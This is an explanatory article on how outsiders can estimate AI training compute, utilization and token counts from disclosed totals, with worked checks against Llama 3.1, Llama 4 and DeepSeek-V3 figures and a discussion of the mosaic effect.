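# Reconstructing AI training recipes from disclosed aggregate figures

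## The figures, the equations that connect them, and the mosaic effect

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, in a run that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. They often publish a few totals for the run, such as the number of parameters, the number of tokens processed and the hours of chip time used. Many withhold the rest of the training recipe (the decisions someone else would need to know to reproduce the model), including the architecture, data mixture, optimizer settings and order of training stages.

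Simple equations relate these totals, or aggregate figures, to one another, so an outsider who has some of them can often calculate others, or can check whether the published ones agree. A rival might do this to copy a recipe, and a researcher or regulator might do it to test a developer's claim.

### The mosaic effect

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that reveal little alone reveal more in combination. The idea comes from intelligence analysis, and American courts developed it in cases under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had hosted its "brainwashing" research, because an informed observer could often deduce from an institution's name which scientists had done the work. The same reasoning lets the government classify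 a compilation of items that are individually unclassified. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen traced the doctrine's history and found that agencies asserted it more aggressively after September 11, 2001. He accepted the logic but objected that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could falsify.

In a radio interview that year, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen added that the argument could extend to almost anything, since any fact might become dangerous when combined with another. Jameel Jaffer similarly wrote in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. Courts have disagreed about whether the government can withhold even simple totals. In 1982 a district court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of drugs that Congress's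 physician had dispensed, reasoning that someone who knew what the drugs treat could learn about the patients. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that an appeal was pending. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, which Pozen described in the interview, a court rejected a mosaic claim and ordered the release of summary statistics on one kind of FBI warrant.

Training runs are an easier case to argue about because the equations are public, so anyone can calculate what an adversary could derive from a token count.

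### Counting operations: C ≈ 6ND

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, in FLOP (floating-point operations). There are two ways to reach it. One goes through the model and its data:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The approximation goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

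The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When a token passes forward through the network, the chip multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backward through the network to find how each parameter should change. At every layer, one calculation finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and another finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the layer before. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains that each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The two together therefore add four operations, for a total of six.

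Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters to process each token. The other parameters add no arithmetic for that token, so N has to be the active count. For example, Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The active count is much smaller because most of the model's layers hold 256 experts and use 8 of them per token. Beam's sparsity ratio, total divided by active, is about 21, so using the total as N would overstate the compute by that factor.

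The formula omits the compute for attention, the step in which the model compares a token with earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the context gets longer, whatever the number of parameters. In the standard architecture that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, it adds a fraction of roughly T/(12d) to the compute, where T is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). If T equals d, that is about 8%. If the context is sixteen times the width, attention would take more compute than everything the formula counts. Developers can reduce this amount. In Beam, five out of six attention layers are limited to the previous 512 tokens, and Reflection AI puts attention at about 2% of the operations in pretraining, the long first stage on general text.

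By convention, C also excludes recomputation. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter, which gives the chip a third more work without training the model any further. Because C excludes this work, it appears as lower efficiency.

Even the definition of N varies. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, while the best-known later work counted them. Pearce and Song explain the difference in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). Looking up an entry in the input table takes essentially no arithmetic, and for a large model the correction is small. Beam's published layer sizes add up to 23.4 billion active parameters only if that table is included, and it accounts for about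 0.8 billion of them, or 3%.

### Counting chip time

The other way to C goes through the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{MFU}$$

Peak FLOP/s is the fastest a chip can calculate in theory, and the manufacturer prints it on the datasheet. An analyst has to know the number format as well as the chip, because a chip does roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

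MFU, or model FLOP utilization, is the rate at which a chip performs the operations the model's architecture requires, as a share of its peak rate. Chips fall well short of that peak because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and because the work never divides evenly. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that MFU is calculated from the architecture and the measured throughput, which makes it less sensitive to recomputation than a hardware counter. Conventions for calculating MFU vary, so two developers could report slightly different MFUs for identical runs. For example, the formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), which follows Google's PaLM model, adds an attention term twice the size of the one in Kaplan's analysis.

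Clusters also break down during training, which lowers goodput, the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training progress that is kept. Goodput excludes time spent on restarts and on steps lost when the run returns to its last checkpoint. If a developer's "20 days" means calendar days, the utilization an outsider calculates from it is MFU multiplied by goodput.

Researchers can estimate a training run's chip count from its power draw, and its chip-hours from its cost. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, calculates power draw by multiplying the number of chips by the power of each, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 (in 2025) for cooling and other overheads. For 4,096 chips of 700 watts, that comes to 5.6 megawatts. The same formula can be solved for the chip count if the power draw is published. Dividing the training cost by the hourly rental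 price per chip gives chip-hours.

### What is known, what is missing

Setting the two expressions for C equal gives one equation with six quantities: N, D, chips, seconds, peak speed and MFU. Any five determine the sixth. In practice, chips and seconds are often reported together as chip-hours, and the datasheet gives the peak speed, which leaves four quantities: active parameters, tokens, chip-hours and MFU. A developer who publishes three of these has in effect published the fourth. Because MFU tends to fall in a known range, publishing two of the other three may also reveal the third approximately.

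Take an invented model with no experts, 50 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens. From these two totals:

- C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- D/N = 100 tokens per parameter

The developer then mentions in an interview that the run took 12 days on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so the cluster could have done at most 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. Dividing the run's training compute by that maximum gives a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 36%. If breakdowns had taken up a tenth of the 12 days, the MFU while the cluster was working would have been 40%. A competitor can therefore estimate the run's efficiency even though the developer never published it.

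If the developer had instead kept the token count secret, a reader could estimate it at between 4.2 and 7.0 trillion from the number of chips, the days of training and the parameter count, assuming 30 to 50% utilization. A reader can also use the same arithmetic to detect a false claim. If the developer had announced 15 trillion tokens for the same run, training would have required 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the cluster could have performed in that time at its theoretical peak.

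Mixture-of-experts models add another unknown because the compute equation uses only the active parameter count. If a developer publishes only the total, outsiders can infer little about compute until they get the sparsity ratio from another source.

### Tokens per parameter, and why the ratio matters

With C fixed, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models to find the best split. They described the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a formula whose constants they fitted to the results:

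$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that no model could avoid. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too few tokens. Since 6ND is fixed, reducing one penalty increases the other, and the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If α and β are about equal, the ratio of the best D to the best N stays constant as compute budgets rise. In the fit, this compute-optimal ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. To test it, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks.

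Other researchers have questioned details of this result, but the ratio has held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) partly reconstructed the underlying data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's stated parameter counts differ by as much as 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, and that the optimum stays near 20 tokens per parameter with either set of counts.

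The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately go far above that ratio, a practice called overtraining, to get a small model that is cheap to run. The invented model, at 100 tokens per parameter, is a mild case. The compute-optimal way to spend its 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have been about 112 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens. Answering a user takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the model as built needs less than half as much compute to serve as the compute-optimal one. Over 10 trillion tokens of use, this saves 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four-fifths of the training compute, in exchange for a somewhat higher loss. A ratio near 20 therefore suggests that the developer wanted the best model for the training budget, while a ratio in the hundreds suggests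 that it expected many users or had to fit the model onto small machines.

A table by Epoch AI gives the ratio for many open-weight models. The figures below come from that table, except Beam's, which follow from Reflection's totals.

| Model | Year | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | 2022 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 29 | 29 |
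| Llama 2-7B | 2023 | 286 | 286 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 248 | 248 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |
| Beam | 2026 | 47 | 1,017 |

Meta trained both Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, and the smaller one is heavily overtrained because Meta wanted a small model in the family. Kimi K2 is harder to interpret because its ratio of tokens to parameters is far above Chinchilla's if we count active parameters, but slightly below it if we count total parameters. Chinchilla's 20-to-1 rule describes dense models, in which the two counts are the same, so it doesn't settle which count to use for a sparse model. Active parameters are the natural choice for estimating compute and running cost, but inferring the developer's intentions from that count alone is less reliable than it would be for a dense model.

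### How errors combine

Since these estimates multiply several factors, their errors multiply too. Suppose an analyst knows the size of a cluster to within a factor of 1.2 and the length of the run to within 1.3, and takes utilization to be between 30 and 50%, which is a factor of 1.3 either side of 39%. If all three errors push the estimate of C in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 2.0. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The square root of the sum of their squared logarithms then gives the logarithm of the combined error, which is a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by an N known only to within a factor of 2 to get D raises these figures to about 4 and 2.2. The largest error dominates, so knowing the exact chip count would barely reduce the 2.2.

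The algebra sometimes shrinks errors. An analyst who knows only the training compute C can assume a ratio r of tokens to parameters and solve for the parameter count, N = √(C/(6r)). Because of the square root, a fourfold error in C becomes only a twofold error in N. But choosing r means assuming what the developer wanted, and raising r from 20 to 500 cuts N by a factor of 5.

Epoch AI grades its database entries by how much they rely on assumptions. Each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" entries should be right to within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones to within 10, and "Speculative" ones to within about 31. The grade describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameters and dataset size. Epoch prefers to estimate compute by counting operations, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. It gives 30 to 50% as typical of large distributed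 runs, and an estimate in which utilization is the only guess still counts as Confident. A missing technical detail can lower the grade. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single chip, the unreported number format could change the compute estimate fourfold.

Beam allows a test of the utilization range because Reflection AI published the figures needed to estimate compute in two ways. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens and 23.4 billion active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware, 6,144 chips at 2,250 trillion operations per second for 21.9 days, could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying that by the reported average MFU of 18% and goodput of 77% gives 3.6 × 10²⁴. The two estimates differ by about 8%, which is close for rounded percentages measured over different windows.

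An outsider without the efficiency figures would have done much worse. Beam's utilization over the whole 21.9 days was about 13%. Assuming 30 to 50% overstates the compute by a factor of 2.3 to 3.9, and even a guess of 40% gives an estimate just outside Epoch's threefold band. The same 30 to 50% assumption implies between 56 and 93 trillion training tokens, when the true number was 23.8 trillion. One run doesn't disprove the range, and a 90% interval should sometimes miss, but the range is based on little data. When Epoch AI studied what drives the growth of training compute, only 22 of the models in its sample had utilization estimates. Beam is also very sparse and ran on new chips. If those are the reasons for its low utilization, the usual assumption will also overstate the compute for similar models.

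### Six levels of recipe knowledge

How much of a recipe someone has recovered depends on what counts as the recipe. A recipe can be divided into six levels, ordered roughly by how far they are from the disclosed totals. Beam's report covers all six.

| Level | What it includes | Do totals reach it? | Example from Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Compute of the run | Yes, by either equation | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
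| Allocation | Split between size and data | Yes, from N and D | 1,017 tokens per active parameter |
| Hardware efficiency | MFU and goodput | Yes, given chips, days and chip type too | About 13% over elapsed time |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, weight decay, batch size, warm-up | Partly, with a scaling law | Peak learning rate of 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Data content | Sources, filters, mixture, repeats | No | 35% English web, 35% code, 24% science and technical text |
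| Training method | Stages, their order, tasks and rewards | No | Two midtraining stages, then reinforcement learning |

Some optimizer settings are easier to recover from disclosed figures than others. The learning rate governs how far each update moves the parameters. Reflection AI found its best value with a law in which the rate falls as the number of training tokens to the power 0.32 and rises with the square root of the batch size, so doubling the tokens alone lowers the rate by a fifth. But the law also has a constant and an exponent for model size, which Reflection fitted on its own smaller models, and an outsider with a different architecture or optimizer would have to fit them again. Batch size can be easier to recover. Reflection's table of settings gives the length of the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs, as both 3,547 steps and 178.53 billion tokens.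 Dividing the tokens by the steps gives 50.3 million tokens per step, or 3,072 sequences of the stated length of 16,384 tokens.

Nobody could infer the finer details of the training data from D. For example, Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens come from a pool of only 13.7 trillion different ones. The run averaged 2.3 passes through the code, but only 0.7 of a pass through the multilingual web text. Reflection also found that standard quality filters would have removed at least 80% of the tokens in its technical web data, and built its own filters.

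The training method can make the estimate of scale too low. After pretraining, Reflection ran reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, on 10,500 chips for four weeks. That is more than twice the chip time of the pretraining run, and 6ND calculated from the published token count includes none of it.

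## Llama 3.1 and Llama 4: testing the arithmetic where the answers are published

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is long out of date, but it makes a good test because Meta published nearly every total the equations use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report by Meta's Llama team, gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an MFU of 38 to 43%. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, covers all three model sizes and lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the largest. The model is dense, so there is only one parameter count to use.

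### From chip-hours to utilization

- Compute: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Capacity of the hardware: 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- Utilization: 34.5%

The compute estimate agrees with Meta's figure, but that proves little, since Meta may well have used the same formula. The chip-hours don't depend on that formula, and they give a utilization lower than any Meta reports. Meta measured 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384 chips, both with sequences of 8,192 tokens, and 38% on 16,384 chips with sequences of 131,072 tokens. The 41% is the natural comparison, although Meta doesn't say how many tokens it trained on in each configuration.

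Breakdowns are an obvious possible cause. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during one 54-day stretch, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, for things like firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, and most came from hardware. The report attributes 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to GPU faults, but its counts add up to 64%. The difference comes from the "faulty GPU" entry, where 148 of 419 is 35%, not the 30.1% printed in the table. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant intervention by staff.

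Meta nevertheless reports "higher than 90% effective training time", its term for goodput. If that held over the 54 days, each interruption took up less than 17 minutes of training time on average.

### What the gap contains

If downtime were the whole explanation, goodput would be 34.5 divided by 41, or 84%, a little below Meta's figure. At 41%, the main run would have needed 26.0 million chip-hours with no downtime, and 28.9 million with 90% goodput. That leaves at least 2 million chip-hours unexplained.

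Some of the missing hours probably went to later training. After the main run, Meta trained the model on about 800 billion more tokens while raising the context length in six stages from 8,192 to 131,072. At 38% utilization, that takes about 1.4 million chip-hours if we ignore attention, and about 3.4 million if we count attention in full and assume every token had the longest context. The true figure is between the two, so this stage alone could account for the missing hours.

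Meta's April 2024 model card for the original Llama 3 models listed 6.4 million hours of "pretraining" for the 70B model and 1.3 million for the 8B. The Llama 3.1 card, published in July, listed 7.0 and 1.46 million hours of "training" for the same sizes, with about 15 trillion tokens in both cases. The July models had a longer context, and Meta fine-tuned them on its own production infrastructure, whereas it had fine-tuned the April models on rented cloud machines. The extra 9 to 12% may therefore include long-context training, fine-tuning or both.

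The remaining possible explanation is how Meta counted operations, since adding attention to 6ND raises the reported MFU. For this model at a context of 8,192 tokens, the PaLM formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* adds 8.4% to the operation count. NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for the model give 9%, but about one point of that comes from setting the number of key-value heads to 16, whereas Meta's report gives 8.

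Both of those count every pair of tokens. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so almost half the pairs are unused, and *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) halves the attention term for the same 405B model. *ForgeTrain* (2026) does the same for its own models. Halving the term reduces the addition to 4.2%.

Meta cites the PaLM paper for its definition of MFU but doesn't print the formula it used. The long-context measurement suggests that the formula included attention. At 131,072 tokens, even the halved attention term is two-thirds as large as 6N. If Meta had left it out, the chips would actually have been running at about 64% of peak, well above the 54% that NVIDIA gets in its tuned benchmark. But Meta blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence, which would have reduced the real work by an unknown amount.

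The table shows the goodput each explanation implies, using an MFU of 41% in every case. For later stages, it assumes they took the same share of the hours as the difference between the April and July figures for the 70B model.

| What else is in the gap besides downtime | Utilization after correction | Implied goodput |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 84% |
| Attention, halved | 36.0% | 88% |
| Attention, in full | 37.4% | 91% |
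| Later training stages | 37.8% | 92% |
| Later stages and attention in full | 40.9% | 100% |

Full attention and later stages each bring goodput above 90% on their own, so Meta's statement is consistent with either. Unless Meta did much of the training in the 43% configuration, they can't both apply in full at these sizes, because that would leave no time for hundreds of interruptions.

Every correction in the table raises the implied goodput, so 84% is a lower bound (80% if the true average MFU was 43%). Even without Meta's statement about effective training time, a reader could have concluded that the cluster spent at least four-fifths of its time on training that counted. This assumes that the 30.84 million hours include time when the chips were reserved but idle. The card describes them only as the total GPU time required, and if Meta left idle time out, the calculation gives no lower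 bound.

Even with the hours broken down by stage, which losses count toward MFU and which toward goodput would depend on the developer. Reflection AI measured a steady MFU of 21% in Beam's pretraining, but slow steps after each restart lowered the average to 18%. A developer who reports the steady figure counts that loss in goodput instead. Meta's figures describe configurations, so they may well be steady figures.

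### Would the ratio have revealed the scaling law?

Llama 3.1 405B saw 38.5 tokens per parameter, nearly twice Chinchilla's 20. An outsider might have taken this for mild overtraining. In fact Meta was aiming for the compute-optimal size. It had trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP, and fitted the best number of tokens as a power of compute:

$$D^{*}(C) = A\,C^{\alpha}, \qquad A = 0.29,\ \alpha = 0.53$$

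Meta extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four thousand times the compute of its largest experiment, and got 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. That is 41 tokens per parameter, within 7% of the ratio it used.

So an outsider who knew that Meta wanted a compute-optimal model could have calculated its optimal ratio almost exactly from the published totals. Without that knowledge, the totals could be explained by Chinchilla's law with some overtraining or by a different law with none. One ratio also isn't enough to determine the two constants A and α, which set how the optimum changes at other scales. Meta also found that the loss changes very little near the optimum at large budgets, so it settled on 405 billion parameters. A developer with that much freedom might have chosen a noticeably different ratio for convenience.

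Meta's published constants don't reproduce its choice either. Putting them into its formula gives 10.5 trillion tokens, which at this budget means a model of about 605 billion parameters and 17 tokens per parameter. Rounding the constants matters, because raising the exponent by 0.01 at this scale multiplies the token count by 1.8. But rounding can't fully explain the mismatch, since even the largest values that round to 0.29 and 0.53 give only 14.3 trillion tokens. Anyone trying to copy Meta's choice would do better to use its two totals than its scaling law.

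### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, its first mixture-of-experts models. Both have 17 billion active parameters, out of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public materials, cites Meta's model card for training totals of about 40 trillion tokens and 5.0 million H100-hours for Scout, and about 22 trillion tokens and 2.38 million H100-hours for Maverick. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists the same token counts, but it copies them from the card, so it isn't independent confirmation.

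6ND gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick. Relative to the H100's 16-bit peak, utilization is 23% for Scout and 26% for Maverick. Both are well below the 34.5% for Llama 3.1 405B, and this time Meta published no MFU to compare them with.

The right peak to use for Llama 4 is uncertain. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the release announcement, describes training in FP8, an 8-bit number format in which the H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second. If Meta trained Scout and Maverick that way, their utilization was only 11% and 13%. The only speed the announcement gives, 390 trillion operations per second per chip, is for Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta was still training. That is 39% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit one. Scout averaged 227 trillion and Maverick 262 trillion, so an outsider who assumed Behemoth's speed for both would have estimated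 69 trillion training tokens for Scout and 33 trillion for Maverick.

Other changes added compute that 6ND leaves out. Meta pretrained Scout with a context of 256,000 tokens, which increases the compute that attention needs per token. This may be why Scout processed fewer tokens per chip-hour than Maverick (8.0 million against 9.2 million) despite having the same number of active parameters. The training data also included images and video frames, and the component that turns them into tokens also uses compute.

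Meta trained Maverick partly to match Behemoth's predictions, a technique called distillation. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, so running it once over a token takes 5.6 times as many operations as training Maverick on that token. Running it over all 22 trillion tokens would have taken 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Maverick's chips could have done in 2.38 million hours at their full 16-bit speed and three-quarters of what they could have done in 8-bit. The published hours must therefore leave out most of that work. This fits Meta's statement that it produced most of these predictions while pretraining Behemoth. It ran Behemoth separately only for data added later, but each trillion tokens of such data would have taken a quarter as much compute as Maverick's own training.

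The Llama 4 announcement gives an overall data mixture of "more than 30 trillion tokens", but *The Llama 4 Herd* warns against confusing this figure with the totals for each model. Using 30 trillion for Maverick would overstate its compute by more than a third.

### How far off an outsider would have been

If Meta had published the chip-hours and active parameters but not the token counts, an analyst might have assumed the chips' 16-bit peak throughput and 40% utilization, the middle of the usual 30 to 50% range.

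| Model | Chip-hours | Actual utilization | Tokens estimated at 40% | Published tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84M | 34.5% | 18T | 15.6T |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0M | 25% | 24T | about 15T |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46M | 14% | 43T | about 15T |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0M | 23% | 70T | about 40T |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38M | 26% | 33T | about 22T |

All five estimates are too high, as was the estimate for Beam, but they are within a factor of three of the published numbers, and the one for the 405B model is only 16% too high. Only the 405B's utilization falls inside the usual range. Using the 8-bit peak would have made the estimates for Scout and Maverick at least three times the published numbers. An analyst working from chip-hours should probably assume a utilization below 40%, especially when the hours may cover more than pretraining.

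Utilization can vary even with the same model and chip. NVIDIA reached 54% with the 405B model on 2,304 H100s, while Meta reached 41% on 16,384, although NVIDIA timed only a short run on synthetic data.

The 8B model has the largest shortfall in utilization, and Meta published too little about it to explain why. Attention accounts for some of the shortfall, since it makes up a larger share of the operations in a small model. In *ForgeTrain*, that share is 18.8% for a model of half a billion parameters, at a context of only 4,096 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, counting attention in full raises utilization from 14% to about 18%, still far below the usual range.

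For the 405B model, the optimizer settings would have given a slightly better estimate of the token count than the chip-hours, without requiring a guess about utilization. Meta planned a learning-rate schedule of 1.2 million steps, with batches of about 8.4 million tokens for the first 2.87 trillion tokens and twice that size afterwards. The full schedule would have covered 17.3 trillion tokens, 11% more than the published count.

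## DeepSeek-V3: from chip-hours to efficiency, and a check against the developer's own numbers

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before it answers. Investors around the world sold technology stocks in response, CTV News reported, and some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost of training.

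Outsiders could examine that suspicion because DeepSeek had published almost every total in the equations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives:

- 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active
- 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens
- 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips (H100s with slower links between chips, made to comply with American export rules)
- 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, or 180,000 per trillion tokens
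- 119,000 chip-hours for lengthening the context and 5,000 for post-training
- a total cost of $5.576 million, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour

Because the hours come broken down by stage, an analyst doesn't have to guess how much later training they include, as with Llama 3.1.

### Epoch AI's reconstruction

In January 2025, Epoch AI used these totals to estimate how efficiently the chips had run:

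- Compute: 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Epoch rounded to 3 × 10²⁴
- Capacity of the hardware: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,500 trillion FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Utilization: 23%

The peak speed of 1,500 trillion rests on the assumptions that the chips calculated in the 8-bit FP8 format and were PCIe cards, which are slower than the SXM version of the same chip.

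The published hours implied a rather inefficient run, whereas hiding a large part of the chip time should have made the run look suspiciously efficient. Epoch therefore thought the reported hours were "if anything high" for a model of this design. Skeptics also pointed out that V3 did much better on benchmarks than Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the compute to train. Epoch attributed this to V3's better architecture, and perhaps to better data.

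Epoch found the low utilization more puzzling than the low cost, and attributed it to traffic between chips. V3's experts are on different chips, so the numbers representing each token must be sent to the eight experts that process it. Epoch estimated that sending them once per layer, over the whole run, would move about 10²⁰ bytes. That would take 11 days over the cluster's network, and training needs several such transfers. DeepSeek's engineers reduced this traffic by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers and by sending it out in 8-bit form. Together these would cut Epoch's 11 days to about three. They also overlapped much of the remaining traffic with computation.

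Anyone can count V3's parameters because the weights are public, and Epoch confirmed from the configuration file that the routed experts hold 653 billion of the 671 billion. But the argument also relies on DeepSeek's count of training tokens, which can't be checked that way. If DeepSeek had halved both the tokens and the hours in its report, the calculated utilization would be the same. The run could also have used more hours than DeepSeek reported, at lower efficiency. The calculation does show that the reported hours were enough to train the model on the reported number of tokens without unusual efficiency.

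### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek's report states that the $5.576 million cost of V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, but many readers took it as the price of creating the model. In *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the research firm SemiAnalysis compared this to mistaking one item on a bill of materials for the whole bill. It estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over the company's history, and believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, shared with the hedge fund. Those chips also served other models, users and the fund's trading, so their cost isn't the price of creating V3 either.

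Two other sources allow a closer estimate. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* gives a guess of two to four times the reported compute for pretraining experiments, or $11 million to $22 million at the same price. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its $5.576 million final run would imply total R&D compute spending of $25 million to $58 million. This is only a rough guide, since the percentages cover everything a company released over a year, and salaries are not included.

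The figure is uncertain even for the costs it covers. DeepSeek assumed the $2 rental price, and Patel and colleagues believe that the company mostly runs its own data centers. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. The 5,000 hours of post-training look very small partly because V3 learned from reasoning examples that an internal R1 model had written, and the hours exclude that model's training.

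### DeepSeek's own efficiency figures

In May 2025 DeepSeek published measurements that can be used to check Epoch's estimate. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a table comparing two designs for the cluster's network. With the design DeepSeek deployed, each chip performed 385 trillion operations per second, an MFU of 38.94%, if attention is counted only between the pairs of tokens the model uses. Counting attention between all pairs raises the figures to 432 trillion and 43.73%.

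The speed behind Epoch's 23% was nearly right, though the percentage itself looks badly wrong beside these. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the seconds in 2.664 million chip-hours gives 343 trillion operations per second, 11% below DeepSeek's lower figure. The difference comes from attention, which 6N leaves out. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, whereas 6N gives 222 billion, and scaling 343 trillion up by that ratio gives 386 trillion.

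The rule of thumb for attention, T/(12d), gives an addition of only 5% at V3's context of 4,096 tokens and width of 7,168. The true addition is about 13%, because the combined width of V3's attention heads is almost three times the model's width, while in the standard architecture the two are equal.

The percentages differ mainly because Epoch and DeepSeek divided by different peaks. Dividing 385 trillion by 38.94% gives 989 trillion, which is the 16-bit peak of the SXM chip. Zhao and colleagues confirm that the cluster used SXM chips, so Epoch's peak of 1,500 trillion didn't apply to any chip in it. The table shows how each choice changes this run's utilization.

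| Peak used as divisor (trillion FLOP/s) | 6ND only (343) | With attention, used pairs (385) | With attention, all pairs (432) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, SXM (989) | 35% | 39% | 44% |
| 8-bit, PCIe (1,500) | 23% | 26% | 29% |
| 8-bit, SXM (1,979) | 17% | 19% | 22% |

No single peak is really correct, since V3's training mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek used the 16-bit peak, which makes efficiency look higher, because a chip that does most of its work in 8 bits could in principle exceed 100% of that peak. But the 16-bit peak also allows a comparison with older models. Using it and 6ND, V3's efficiency is 35%, almost the same as Llama 3.1 405B's.

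The choice of peak would have mattered much more if DeepSeek had kept the token count secret. An analyst who assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 17 trillion tokens with the 16-bit peak, 26 trillion with Epoch's and 34 trillion with the 8-bit SXM peak. The true number was 14.8 trillion. In March 2026 Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch, were still mixing up the peaks. They gave the H800 a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, which belongs to the SXM version, and an 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion, which belongs to the PCIe version, so the ratio is about 1.5 instead of 2.

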